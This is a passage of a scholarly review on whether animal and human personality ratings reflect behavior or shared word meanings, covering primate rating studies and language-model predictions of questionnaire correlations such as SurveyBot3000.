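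The Chester ratings also show how easily researchers can mistake overlap in meaning for a discovery about animals. The rater used a second questionnaire that measured boldness, meanness and disinhibition (lack of restraint). Murray and colleagues expected disinhibition and conscientiousness to correlate negatively because their definitions contrast, and found a correlation of −0.69. Meanness and agreeableness correlated at −0.82. The researchers treat these results as evidence that the questionnaires are valid. But one person gave all the ratings, and the systematic distortion hypothesis also predicts negative correlations from these definitions, however the chimpanzees behave.

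Boldness on one questionnaire and emotional stability on the other correlated at only 0.03. This result doesn't fit this explanation, because both questionnaires include anxiety as a sign of a low score on these traits. The two experts' boldness ratings agreed at only 0.42, but this limited reliability alone would not hide a strong correlation.

### Great apes in 14 tests

Researchers can detect a stereotype by having people rate photographs, but they need a record of behavior to check keepers' ratings. Jana Uher and Jens Asendorpf recorded the behavior of 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo, five each of bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Uher first reviewed what biologists had written about these species and paired behaviors with situations. For instance, when an ape meets an unfamiliar object, noticing it quickly indicates vigilance, investigating it curiosity, playing with it playfulness,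 and running away from it anxiousness.

The researchers then measured 76 behaviors in 14 laboratory tests and two group settings. In one test, they offered apes ordinary apple slices and oddly colored food, and recorded how long each ape took to touch the colored pieces and how many it rejected. In another, a masked and gloved experimenter offered food. They repeated almost all the tests, coded more than 120 hours of video and watched the apes for another 240 hours.

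Ten keepers rated the apes on two kinds of items, without seeing the results. Some items named a trait with an adjective, such as "very curious". The others used only verbs to describe an act in a particular situation, such as touching new objects at length. Averaged over 17 traits, the correlation between the two kinds of ratings was 0.71. The verb ratings correlated with the measured behavior at 0.56, and the adjective ratings at 0.35.

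This fits Semin and Greenslade's argument that verbs keep raters closer to behavior than adjectives do. But the verb items had an advantage because they described some of the same acts the tests measured. An adjective may accurately describe something the tests left out.

Keepers' ratings of how friendly an ape was to other apes had no relation to how much it groomed them or sat in contact with them (−0.06). When the items asked about those acts directly, the keepers' ratings correlated with recorded behavior at 0.63, so they knew which apes did these things but apparently meant something else by "friendly". "Excitable" also had a narrower meaning than the researchers expected. Ratings of it correlated somewhat with how apes reacted to sudden noises and masked humans (0.42), but hardly at all with how they behaved before feeding (0.07).

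Uher and Asendorpf argue that these results count against the view that ratings of animals only reflect raters' implicit personality theories. The keepers agreed more about traits that were easier to see in the animals' behavior, as they should if they were relying on observation. One weakness is that the correlations combine four species. If gorillas play less than bonobos and the keepers know it, ratings and behavior will correlate even if the keepers can't tell which gorillas are more playful than others.

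### Capuchins and their 146 measures

Uher and Visalberghi used a similar design with capuchin monkeys. Forty-nine people at nine institutions rated 150 monkeys, but the researchers measured behavior only at a primate center in Rome. The behavioral data came from *Contextualised behavioural measurements of personality differences obtained in behavioural tests* (2013), in which Uher, Addessi and Visalberghi studied 26 adult monkeys. They made 146 measurements in 17 situations, and spent about 31 hours recording each monkey that took part in everything.

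Thirteen people rated the monkeys in Rome. Across 20 traits, their verb and adjective ratings correlated with each other at 0.73. Both kinds of ratings correlated with behavior at just under 0.4 (0.38 and 0.39), so the advantage that verbs had in the ape study disappeared. The averages hide large differences between traits:

| Trait | Verbs with adjectives | Verbs with behavior | Adjectives with behavior |
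|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness to other monkeys | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Playfulness | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Gregariousness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Impulsiveness | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Competitiveness | 0.90 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Vigilance | 0.72 | −0.12 | −0.06 |

The raters in Rome knew which monkeys attacked others and which ones played. On competitiveness, they answered both kinds of items in nearly the same way, but their answers were unrelated to what the researchers measured. Each correlation with behavior is uncertain because it comes from 15 to 26 monkeys, and in samples that small, unrelated measures can correlate at about 0.4 or 0.5 by chance.

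The 0.73 correlation is also a poor standard for judging the other two. The same people gave both kinds of ratings in the same session, so anyone who overestimated a monkey would probably overestimate it on both. A fairer comparison would use verb ratings from half of the raters and adjective ratings from the other half.

The same problem affects Uher and Visalberghi's account of how raters form impressions. They suggest that people first notice specific acts and later sum them up in an adjective. For eight traits, behavior no longer significantly predicted the adjective ratings once they held the verb ratings constant. Their account predicts this result, but a bias that affects both kinds of ratings would also make the verb ratings predict the adjective ratings better than behavior does.

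### Male monkeys and human stereotypes

If raters rely on stereotypes about males and females, their ratings should show sex differences that are missing from the behavior. Uher and Visalberghi looked for such cases among 27 monkeys in Rome, and did the same for age and for whether a human had raised the monkey by hand. They measured each difference between two groups in standard deviations. A negative number in this table means that the difference went the other way:

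| Difference | In behavior | In ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Males more aggressive to other monkeys | 1.69 | 1.06 to 1.29 |
| Males more dominant | 1.68 | 0.42 to 0.90 |
| Males more anxious | 0.48 | −1.33 to −1.29 |
| Younger monkeys more impulsive | 2.00 | −0.09 to 0.02 |
| Hand-reared monkeys more distractible | 1.37 | −0.29 |

The ratings showed sex differences on 12 of the 20 traits, but the behavioral measures showed them only for aggressiveness and dominance. For example, raters described males as more curious, competitive and persistent. Uher and Visalberghi think the raters were applying stereotypes about people. *From observations of individual behaviour to social representations of personality* (Uher, Werner and Gosselt, 2013) reports similarly complicated mismatches in macaques. That study followed 104 animals over three years and collected ratings from 99 experts and novices.

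The result for anxiousness is the best evidence of distortion, because the ratings and the behavior gave opposite results. The raters may have noticed that males were dominant and inferred that they were not anxious. But a male who never backs down from another monkey may still be afraid of a stranger or a sudden noise. If the tests for the capuchins were like those for the apes, they measured fear of such things, while the raters may have been thinking of fear of other monkeys.

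Stereotypes do not explain the rest of the table very well. People commonly expect the young to be more impulsive, and the younger monkeys were, but the raters did not report it. The raters also understated how much more dominant the males were, although a stereotype would probably have led them to exaggerate the difference. Perhaps they compared each monkey with others of its own age and sex. A young monkey that is impulsive compared with the whole group may be ordinary for its age.

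The lack of significant sex differences in behavior is also weak evidence. With 11 males and 16 females, a difference has to reach about 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and some behavioral measures covered fewer monkeys. Males could have been moderately more curious without the tests detecting it.

### What raters take an item to mean

A year after the ratings, Uher and Visalberghi asked six of the raters to explain the items in their own words. The raters explained adjectives by describing how such a monkey typically behaves, and acts by describing what type of monkey does them more often than others. The researchers sorted the answers into their 21 traits. Only 54.1% of the words and phrases fitted the trait that the item was meant to measure, or 60.5% if closely related traits such as curiosity and inventiveness count as a match.

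One item described a monkey that arrives quickly when there is food. The researchers meant it as a sign of interest in food, and some raters called such a monkey "gluttonous" or "voracious", but several called it "dominant". Another item described a monkey that jumps at the grate and may try to grab a person standing there. Some raters thought this monkey was bold, and others thought it felt threatened.

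The second example is a real disagreement about what the act means. The first may not be, because a rater can understand that an item is about food and still think that the monkeys who get there first are dominant. The question encouraged such answers by asking what type of monkey does this. The 54.1% therefore combines misunderstandings of the items with beliefs, possibly correct, about which traits go together. This could also explain why adjectives, for which the researchers asked about behavior instead of types, produced a better match (72.0% against 53.9%).

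The systematic distortion hypothesis depends on errors that raters share. Misunderstandings unique to individual raters would partly cancel in the average ratings. The link between food and dominance is a better candidate for a shared error because several raters mentioned it independently. It also appeared in the ratings of all 150 monkeys, where interest in food and dominance belonged to the same factor.

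### Biased raters or narrow tests

Random error explains part of the gap between ratings and behavior in the capuchins, but probably not all of it. The behavioral scores for each trait correlated at about 0.66 between two rounds of testing, which implies a reliability of about 0.80 when the rounds are combined. The average ratings in Rome had a reliability of about 0.65. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without random error:

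$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.65}} \approx 0.53$$

The same calculation for the apes raises the correlation with behavior from 0.56 to about 0.67 for verb ratings, and from 0.35 to about 0.41 for adjectives. These estimates are rough, but both are still well below 1, and either bias or a mismatch between what the tests measured and what the raters had in mind could explain much of the difference.

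The capuchin data give some evidence of a mismatch between ratings and behavior. Different behavioral measures of the same trait agreed with each other at only about 0.27, compared with 0.53 for rating items. For example, a monkey that explored one new object often did not explore another. Newcomb found a similar contrast between ratings and behavior at the summer camp. Either single tests are poor measures of curiosity, or curious behaviors are less closely related than raters suppose. If the tests were merely noisy, recording more behaviors should have helped, but traits with more measures were not clearly more consistent.

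The one-label objection is weaker here than it was against Shweder and D'Andrade, because these studies mostly compare a rating of one trait with behavior that represents the same trait. But for the same reason, they provide little evidence for or against the central claim of the systematic distortion hypothesis, which is about how different traits correlate.

Uher drew very different conclusions from similar numbers. In 2008, she and Asendorpf took the correlations with behavior as evidence that ratings are valid. In 2016, she and Visalberghi argued that ratings cannot capture behavior at all, because raters rely on memory and interpret the categories differently. The later conclusion is too strong, because ratings that correlate with recorded aggression at about 0.8 do contain information about behavior, even if other ratings contain hardly any.

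A mixture of both problems fits the results best. Raters do well on conspicuous acts such as fighting, playing and approaching people, but badly on traits such as vigilance and impulsiveness, which require more interpretation and are also the hardest for researchers to test well. Raters probably fill some of the gaps with shared assumptions about what words mean, but this cannot explain all the results, because they sometimes gave unrelated answers to items that should have meant nearly the same thing.

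Uher and Visalberghi also claim that the structure of ratings cannot reflect the structure of behavior, but their study could not test this. They analyzed 52 items for all 150 monkeys and found five factors, which they named dominant-competitive-aggressive, curious-inventive-persistent, playful-active-impulsive, gregarious-prosocial and excitable-vigilant. The three items about anxiousness fell under three different factors. Screaming and fleeing in a conflict indicated low dominance, keeping away from unknown objects indicated low curiosity, and the adjective "anxious" went with excitability.

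The raters may have noticed that monkeys can be brave with objects and timid with each other. But someone who had never seen a capuchin could work out that fleeing is the opposite of dominating and that avoiding new objects is the opposite of being curious. Telling these explanations apart would require both a semantic matrix and a behavior matrix. The researchers did not compute a semantic matrix, and they had too few monkeys to factor-analyze the behavior. Twenty traits make 190 pairs, and with at most 26 animals, chance alone could shift any one correlation by almost 0.4 in either direction.

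## Whether the structure of animal ratings comes from raters, items or animals, 2006 to 2022

The capuchin researchers had too few monkeys to test whether the factors in their ratings matched the monkeys' behavior. Alexander Weiss, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, and his colleagues studied the same problem mostly without records of behavior, by changing the raters or the species and checking whether the factors changed too.

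### Human words for chimpanzees

Their questionnaire derives from a study of 100 zoo chimpanzees by James King and A. J. Figueredo, *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality* (1997). Keepers, volunteers and researchers rated the animals on 43 adjectives, and the ratings produced six factors. Five resembled the human Big Five. The sixth, Dominance, concerned success in competition.

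The resemblance may come partly from how King chose the words. Weiss (2017) recounts in *Exploring Factor Space (and Other Adventures) with the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire* that King took 41 of the 43 adjectives from a list of words for the human Big Five. He then described each adjective in one to three sentences about chimpanzee behavior. A fearful chimpanzee, for instance, overreacts to threats by screaming, grimacing or running away. The five familiar factors might therefore reflect what the words mean, or keepers' assumption that traits go together in chimpanzees as they do in people.

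Weiss replies that this questionnaire and its successors have never produced only the human five factors in apes. A questionnaire made from human Big Five words did not produce the Big Five in spotted hyenas either. The clearest departure is dominance, which combines words from several human factors. King's choice of words evidently did not determine the whole result. Keepers' beliefs could still have influenced it, since anyone who works with chimpanzees knows that they compete for rank and may rate an animal as a typical leader or underling.

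### Removing differences between raters

Weiss, Inoue-Murayama and colleagues (2012), in *All too human?*, used statistics to separate what raters and animals contribute to ratings of chimpanzees and orangutans.

One of their analyses removed differences in how high each rater's ratings were, both overall and on each item. Suppose Peter rates four orangutans at one zoo and Paula rates four at another (the numbers are invented):

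| | Curious | Playful |
|---|---|---|
| Peter's four orangutans | 7, 7, 5, 5 | 7, 5, 7, 5 |
| Paula's four orangutans | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 3, 1 |

Across all eight orangutans, the two items correlate at 0.80, but within each zoo they correlate at 0. The correlation arises only because Peter gives higher ratings than Paula on both items. Perhaps he is curious and playful himself and projects this onto every orangutan. Subtracting each rater's average (6 for Peter and 2 for Paula) removes the correlation.

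In the real data, the known dimensions remained after this correction. Weiss and colleagues also used multilevel factor analysis, which separates differences between raters from differences between animals and extracts the factors only from the differences between animals. These dimensions were also similar to the published ones. Projection that varies from rater to rater therefore does not explain the published dimensions.

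Neither analysis removes the kind of error that the systematic distortion hypothesis predicts, which comes from a belief that all raters share. If Peter and Paula both infer playfulness from curiosity, Peter's ratings for "playful" will be 7, 7, 5, 5 and Paula's will be 3, 3, 1, 1. Subtracting each rater's average leaves a perfect correlation between the two traits, even if neither rater has noticed how much any orangutan plays.

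A third analysis gives some evidence about shared beliefs. Weiss and colleagues removed the differences between animals, leaving the raters' disagreements about the same animal. If Peter rates an orangutan as more curious than Paula does, and both infer playfulness from curiosity, he will also rate it as more playful. A shared belief should therefore produce the same dimensions in the disagreements as in the ratings, but the researchers found different ones. In human data, by contrast, McCrae and colleagues found the five factors again in the part of the correlations they attributed to rater bias.

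This result is evidence against the shared-beliefs explanation, but it is not conclusive. Some raters are more generous than others, and this could hide a weaker pattern in the disagreements. Also, if two raters agree exactly about which orangutans are curious, and both infer playfulness from curiosity, they will agree about playfulness too, leaving no disagreement to analyze. Weiss and colleagues concluded that genetic and evolutionary relatedness best explains why ape and human personalities look alike, but these analyses cannot establish that.

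### Raters in Japan

Researchers can also look for raters who may hold different beliefs. In the 2009 study of chimpanzees in Japan, Weiss and colleagues had 46 employees of zoos, research institutes and a sanctuary rate 146 animals on a translated and expanded version of the questionnaire. They instructed the raters to rely on overall impressions instead of estimating how often particular behaviors occurred.

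To compare the factors with those of King and Figueredo, the researchers used the congruence coefficient. Each item has a loading on each factor, a number that shows how closely the item follows the factor. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the loadings of item $i$ on a factor in two samples, the congruence is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \sum b_i^2}}$$

For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 in one sample and 0.6, 0.8 and 0 in the other give a congruence of 0.96. The researchers first rotated the Japanese factors to match the American ones as closely as possible, which tends to raise congruence. They considered a congruence of 0.85 acceptable.

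The overall congruence was 0.85. It was 0.91 for Extraversion and 0.89 each for Dominance, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness. Openness (0.71) and Neuroticism (0.69) did not replicate. The same two factors had failed to replicate in an African sanctuary and an American research center, so Weiss and colleagues attributed the failure to the small number of items that defined them rather than to Japanese culture.

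Weiss and colleagues argued that if raters' beliefs strongly shaped the factors, the Japanese structure should have been more human-like, because Japanese culture is more accepting of anthropomorphism. This prediction is doubtful, because people can be more willing to see personality in animals without having different ideas about which traits go together. Weiss and colleagues themselves cite a study that found the five-factor model in ratings of people from 50 cultures, so Japanese and American raters may well have similar ideas about personality.

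The study also cannot rule out an effect of meaning, because the Japanese questionnaire was a translation. To check it, a second translator put it back into English, and the researchers corrected any inconsistencies. If this worked, items with similar meanings in English also have similar meanings in Japanese, so the semantic matrix is much the same in both languages. Factors that came entirely from the meanings of the items would then replicate in Japan. The study is still good evidence that the factors don't come from beliefs peculiar to American raters.

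### The same items for other species

Rating different species on the same items is a better test of whether word meanings determine the factors, because "playful" and "inventive" are about as similar in meaning when a keeper rates a chimpanzee as when a keeper rates a bonobo. If meaning determined the factors, every species should have the same ones.

Weiss, Staes and colleagues (2015), in *Personality in bonobos*, collected ratings of 154 bonobos, about 80% of the captive population in Europe and the United States. The ratings also produced six factors, which the researchers compared with the factors from three samples of chimpanzees:

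| Bonobo factor | Chimpanzees in American zoos | Chimpanzees at an American research center | Chimpanzees in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Openness | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Agreeableness | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Extraversion | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Attentiveness | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Overall | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

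The bonobo factor Assertiveness resembles Dominance in chimpanzees, but Attentiveness has no chimpanzee counterpart. Chimpanzees rated as disorganized or clumsy also tended to be rated as reckless. In bonobos, "disorganized", "clumsy" and "distractible" formed a separate factor, Attentiveness.

The item "active" loaded on Extraversion in the Japanese chimpanzees (0.71), along with "sociable", but on Openness in bonobos (0.77), along with "inquisitive" and "inventive". Its loading on Extraversion in bonobos was only 0.21. "Playful" shifted in the same direction, but less sharply, since it already had a loading of 0.50 on Openness in the Japanese chimpanzees.

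Weiss and colleagues concede that such differences might be due to chance, because 154 animals is a small sample for factor analysis, but note that the pattern was consistent across all three chimpanzee samples. However, all three comparisons used the same bonobos, so a chance pattern in the bonobo ratings would affect all of them. The overall figures don't clearly distinguish the species either, because the chimpanzees in American zoos matched the bonobos more closely (0.91) than they matched the chimpanzees in Japan in the earlier study (0.85).

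Factors can also differ within a species. Weiss notes in *A human model for primate personality* that the factors in wild bonobos differ markedly from those in zoo bonobos. A study of wild bonobos found no dominance factor. So a difference between one sample of chimpanzees and one of bonobos is not necessarily a difference between the species.

The structure also depends on the choice of items. In 2006, Weiss and his colleagues found no separate Conscientiousness factor in orangutans. Some of its content had merged with Openness into a factor they called Intellect. They suspected that the questionnaire lacked suitable items for a species that lives mostly alone, and later added "thoughtless", "distractible" and "quitting". In brown capuchins, "active" and "playful" belonged to Openness when raters used the ape questionnaire, but Uher and Visalberghi, using their own items, found them in a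 different factor from "curious" and "inventive".

The macaque evidence is stronger because researchers could relate the factors to something they knew independently about each species. In 2015, Mark Adams and colleagues compared six macaque species, some despotic, with strict hierarchies, and others more tolerant. How the items about aggression and social competence grouped together varied with how despotic the species was. The meanings of the words alone would not predict this. However, six species are very few, and people who work with macaques may know which species are reputed to be despotic.

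### Humans on the ape questionnaire

Researchers have also had people rate other people on the ape questionnaire. If its wording produces the Dominance factor, the factor should appear in ratings of humans too. It is reasonable to suspect the wording because some of the sentences that explain items such as "dominant", "submissive" and "bullying" refer to competition.

*Dominance in Human Personality Space and in Hominoid Phylogeny* (2022) reports 264 ratings of humans by people who knew them, mostly students in Texas. The researchers made small changes to the explanatory sentences, such as replacing "enclosure" with "environment". The ratings produced five factors that resembled the Big Five, and no Dominance factor. The items that belong to it in apes were spread over all five factors. "Anxious" and "vulnerable", for instance, belonged to Neuroticism. This table gives the highest loadings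 of five other items:

| Item | Chimpanzees in Japan | Bonobos | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Dominance, 0.82 | Assertiveness, 0.68 | Agreeableness, −0.62 |
| Submissive | Dominance, −0.78 | Assertiveness, −0.64 | Agreeableness, 0.38 |
| Independent | Dominance, 0.43 | Assertiveness, 0.71 | Openness, 0.48 |
| Decisive | Dominance, 0.55 | Assertiveness, 0.54 | Conscientiousness, 0.64 |
| Timid | Dominance, −0.59 | Assertiveness, −0.76 | Extraversion, −0.54 |

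Raters see timid apes as low in dominance but timid people as unsociable. If the meanings of the words determined the factors, this difference should not exist. Latzman and colleagues found something similar in 2016 with another chimpanzee questionnaire. People's scores on its Dominance scale correlated negatively with Neuroticism and about as strongly, but positively, with Extraversion, so one broad trait in chimpanzees overlaps with two in humans.

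But some groups of words stay together in all three species. "Dominant" and "submissive" are always opposed on the same factor. "Bullying" and "aggressive" have similar loadings on Conscientiousness in the Japanese chimpanzees (−0.59 and −0.68) and in bonobos (−0.76 and −0.75), and on Agreeableness in humans (−0.60 for both). "Inventive" and "inquisitive" also stay together. These are only a few of the items, but they suggest that words with very similar or opposite meanings stay linked in any species, while these groups can combine into different broad factors. Meaning would then explain only part of the structure.

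The raters also differ between species, since keepers and researchers rated the apes and students rated the humans. The words may differ in meaning too. A dominant chimpanzee takes food from others and displaces them, while a dominant person may just be bossy. If so, the semantic matrix could differ between species even though the questionnaires use nearly the same words. One could test this by asking people how similar "dominant" and "timid" are when they describe a chimpanzee, and then when they describe a person.

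Changing the raters can change the factors even when the species stays the same. When 806 people rated themselves on the ape questionnaire, "dominant" and "manipulative" joined "inventive" and "innovative" in a factor that combined Dominance and Openness. The study's explanation is that people are reluctant to describe themselves as dominant or bullying. After rotation, the structure was still fairly similar to the one from ratings by others, with an overall congruence of 0.935, but a researcher who saw only the original factors might have concluded that the two sets of ratings described different species.

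The human data also show that a clear factor does not require accurate ratings. Neuroticism emerged clearly when people rated others, with "vulnerable", "fearful" and "anxious" at one end. Yet the 61 pairs of people who rated both themselves and each other did not agree at all about who was neurotic (reliability −0.24, effectively zero). They did no better on a standard human questionnaire. These pairs supplied only 62 of the 264 ratings and, according to the study, may not have known each other well enough.

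### Factors from recorded behavior

A more direct approach is to factor-analyze only the behavioral data. Weiss cites three studies that did this, in Hanuman langurs, crested macaques and bonobos, and reports that the factors resembled those expected from ratings of the same or closely related species. Konečná and colleagues (2008) had both ratings and behavioral data for the langurs and found similar structures in each.

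This is the best evidence in the primate research that some of the structure comes from the animals, because a rater's beliefs cannot directly create a correlation between two counts of behavior. But checking whether factors resemble each other is a looser test than correlating matrices. Researchers might call two factors "sociability", one because it includes grooming and the other because it includes the word "friendly", even if the two would rank the animals differently, as grooming and friendliness ratings did for the apes at Leipzig Zoo.

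The observers' choice of behaviors also affects which factors appear. If they record grooming, sitting in contact and approaching others as separate categories, a sociability factor is likely to appear because one friendly encounter can involve all three. A full test would compare ratings and behavior on the same items while holding similarity in meaning constant.

### Beliefs about each species

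In *A human model for primate personality*, Weiss concludes that similarity in meaning, implicit personality theories and anthropomorphic projection do not explain the structure of primate ratings. His case is good against the claim that meaning explains all of that structure, because ratings on nearly the same words yield a Dominance factor in chimpanzees but not in humans, and the factors in recorded behavior resemble those in ratings.

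His case against implicit personality theories is weaker, because raters may have a different theory for each species. Someone who thinks chimpanzees fight for rank may assume that a timid chimpanzee is submissive but that a timid person is just shy. Ratings based on these beliefs would differ between species even if the animals' behavior did not. The 2022 study acknowledges that it did not test whether people use the items in the same way for species with different social systems.

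The bonobo ratings give some evidence that raters weren't simply applying a stereotype of the species. The ratings produced a strong Assertiveness factor, even though bonobos have a reputation for being peaceful and egalitarian and some researchers had predicted that they would have no dominance factor. Observers have also recorded steep hierarchies among captive bonobos. The raters, who had known the animals for almost six years on average, seem to have relied more on what they saw than on the species' reputation. But they may also have formed a general idea of how captive bonobos behave and used it to fill in what they didn't know about each animal.

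Researchers could measure such beliefs by asking keepers to rate imaginary chimpanzees and bonobos on the questionnaire, much as Semin and Greenslade had students rate imaginary extraverts and introverts. If "active" correlated with "sociable" in the imaginary chimpanzees and with "inventive" in the imaginary bonobos, the keepers' beliefs would be enough to explain why the item moved. Those beliefs might still be true, so the researchers would also have to record whether active bonobos explore more new objects than inactive ones.

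## Predicting human questionnaire correlations from wording alone, 2014 to 2026

The primate researchers argued about what their items meant, mostly without measuring how similar the items were in meaning. Measuring this with human judges is slow, because a 60-item questionnaire has 1,770 pairs of items. By 2014, computer programs could score the similarity of every pair from the text alone, and researchers began using these scores to predict how people's answers would correlate.

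The predictions were often good enough to revive the suspicion that questionnaires measure language. According to *What are we really measuring?*, the influence of wording on the structure of questionnaires often "rivals or exceeds" that of the traits they are meant to measure. But text can predict a correlation that wording did not cause. Suppose a health questionnaire includes "I smoke every day" and "I cough in the morning". The answers correlate because smoke irritates the lungs, but a program may score the two sentences as related because many texts mention smoking and coughing together.

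A program that predicts questionnaire correlations from wording can draw on three kinds of information. One is overlap in meaning, as between "I like my job" and "I enjoy my work". Another is what writers have recorded about people, including real patterns and mistaken beliefs. The third is human questionnaire answers, if researchers used any to train or adjust the program. Only overlap in meaning supports the claim that a questionnaire counts the same thing twice.

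### Leadership surveys

*Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) reported the first large test. Their semantic theory of survey response holds that correlations between survey items come mainly from the items' meanings. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will say the same of "Tomorrow is Tuesday", and someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job". No one can predict how a person will answer the first item in each pair, but that answer largely determines the second.

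Two kinds of program scored similarity. Latent semantic analysis treats words as similar in meaning if they appear in similar texts. The texts here were about 460,000 newspaper articles, business articles and press releases. This method can score "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" as similar although they share no words. The other program, MI, looks words up in WordNet, a database in which linguists arranged words by meaning.

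The researchers then used regression to find the combination of scores that best fitted the correlations in four Norwegian samples. The percentages show how much of the variation among the correlations each regression explained:

| Sample | Questionnaire | Similarity scores | Scores plus each item's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 employees of a financial company | Leadership | 79% | 86% |
| 255 employees of a research agency | Leadership, motivation and work | 53% | 68% |
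| 981 employees of the armed forces | Leadership, motivation and work | 47% | 87% |
| 5,332 business students | Big Five personality | 0.4% | – |

The often-quoted 86% comes from a regression that used both the similarity of the items' wording and information about which scale each item belonged to. With the scale information included, the average predicted correlation between two scales was identical to the observed average. This match would occur even if the similarity scores were useless, because a regression that can set a separate level for each pair of scales will reproduce their averages.

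The 79% also depended on information that the programs did not supply, because neither program handles opposites. For example, "It is raining" and "It is not raining" get a high similarity score. In the first sample, employees rated their supervisors on 45 items, and 264 of the 990 correlations were negative, mostly because two of the scales describe bad leadership. Arnulf and colleagues therefore used a rule from leadership theory and put a minus sign on every pair that combined an item from these two scales with an item from another scale. This correctly identified 255 of the negative correlations.

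The regression mainly separated good leadership from bad, and much of its success seems to have come from the minus sign. For correlations between leadership items and items about results, it predicted averages between 0.42 and 0.48 for all seven scales without a minus sign, and −0.25 for both bad-leadership scales, which had one. The observed averages were close to 0.5 for six of the seven scales but only 0.16 for the other, and they were −0.19 and −0.36 for the two bad-leadership scales.

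Halo could produce the same division, however little the items overlap in meaning.

WordNet contains relations between words and few facts about managers, so the scores from MI mostly reflect meaning, while scores from newspapers reflect more than meaning. Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018), in *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, found that business journalism best explained answers about leadership, press releases those about organizational results, and ordinary newspapers the relations among motivation items. The basic meanings of the words probably differ little between these publications, so some of the predictive power may come from what each kind of writer associates with leadership or success. The 2014 figures also depended on human answers, because the researchers fitted each regression to the same correlations it was supposed to explain.

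The programs analyzed the items in English, but people answered them in Norwegian, which favors meaning as the explanation. The 2014 paper concludes that similar survey results in two countries may show only that the questionnaire was translated correctly.

In 2018 the group also simulated individual answers. They deleted most of the answers 153 people had given to the leadership questionnaire and calculated replacements from the remaining answers and the similarity scores. The similarity scores helped, but by very different amounts depending on how many of the 45 answers were replaced. With 33 replaced, the result correlated with a person's real answers at 0.61 on average, compared with 0.50 with random numbers in place of the scores. With 39 replaced the figures were 0.34 and 0.31, and with 42 they were 0.44 and 0.14.

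The near-zero result for personality did not surprise the researchers, who thought test developers deliberately choose varied items. But the researchers' programs may also have been too crude, since newer ones predict answers to personality items much better.

### From embeddings to a semantic matrix

The newer programs represent each item as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and compare two items by the cosine of their embeddings. The cosine is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The congruence coefficient is the same calculation applied to factor loadings. The cosines for every pair of items make up the semantic matrix.

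Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for how much a word concerns emotion, whether the emotion is peaceful or troubled, and how much the word concerns timekeeping. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and one usually can't say what a single number stands for. Let "calm" be (3, 1, 0), "anxious" (3, −1, 0) and "punctual" (1, 0, 3). For "calm" and "anxious", the cosine is (9 − 1 + 0)/10 = 0.80. The whole matrix is:

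| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| calm, anxious | 0.80 |
| calm, punctual | 0.30 |
| anxious, punctual | 0.30 |

"Calm" and "anxious" score as the most similar pair because they share a topic, though people who call themselves calm will usually deny being anxious. *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text alone* (Hommel and Arslan, 2025) gives a real example in which a widely used model scored "I am the life of the party" as slightly more similar to "I keep in the background" (0.35) than to "I make friends easily" (0.32).

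A simple remedy is to multiply the embedding of every reverse-keyed item by −1. "Anxious" becomes (−3, 1, 0), and its cosine with "calm" falls to −0.80, as desired. But this reverses the topic along with the claim, so the cosine with "punctual" also changes, from 0.30 to −0.30, although "anxious" doesn't imply being late.

### SurveyBot3000

Hommel and Arslan instead trained a model to recognize opposites. They started with about 570,000 pairs of sentences that people had labeled as contradictory, compatible or neutral. For contradictory pairs, such as "the moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day", they made the target similarity negative.

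They then trained the model on the correlations between 74,339 pairs of questionnaire items in real survey data. Before this, the model gave too much weight to words like "often", so it scored "I often feel blue" as about as similar to an item about untidiness as to one about a lack of direction in life. The second round of training was meant to correct this and to "teach it about personality structure". They called the result SurveyBot3000.

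They first tested it in a pilot on 87,153 pairs of items from a dataset they had kept out of training. For a preregistered study, they published the model's predictions for 246 items from many areas of psychology before collecting any answers. They measured accuracy as the matrix correlation between predicted and observed correlations:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, single items | 0.19 | 0.71 |
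| Pilot, whole scales | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Preregistered, single items | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Preregistered, whole scales | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The values after training include a correction for sampling error, which adds at most 0.04. The preregistered rules for excluding careless participants would have left only 136 of 470 people, so the researchers relaxed the rules and kept 387. This choice barely affected the accuracy for single items.

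These are good predictions for a free and instant method. When the model predicts a positive correlation between two scales, its estimate is about as accurate as one from a survey of 20 people. Its negative estimates are about as accurate as those from a survey of 80. Correlations between scales are easier to predict than correlations between items because averaging cancels some of the errors. The researchers also helped the scale predictions by using the scoring key to reverse the embeddings of reverse-keyed items.

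The model still handled opposites poorly, getting the sign wrong for 19% of the positive correlations it predicted between items and 16% of the negative ones. If a person had fixed the signs, the uncorrected accuracy would have risen from 0.57 to 0.68.

Hommel and Arslan write that the model explained most of the variation between scales from "nothing but semantic information contained in the items". By their definition, every pattern of word use is semantic, so learning that smokers cough counts as learning something about the meaning of "smoke". The systematic distortion hypothesis needs a narrower definition, because it contrasts the meanings of words with facts about people.

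On the narrower definition, the 0.59 mixes all three kinds of information. Squaring the preregistered accuracies for items shows that the model explained about 11% of the variation before training and 35% afterwards. Training the model to recognize contradictions improved how it represented meaning, but training it on survey correlations gave it information about how people answer. None of the test items appeared in the training data, so the model could not have memorized their correlations. It could still have learned, for example, that people who report worrying also tend to report sadness, and applied this to new items about worry and sadness. The overall figures do not show how much each round of training contributed.

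### Models without training on questionnaires

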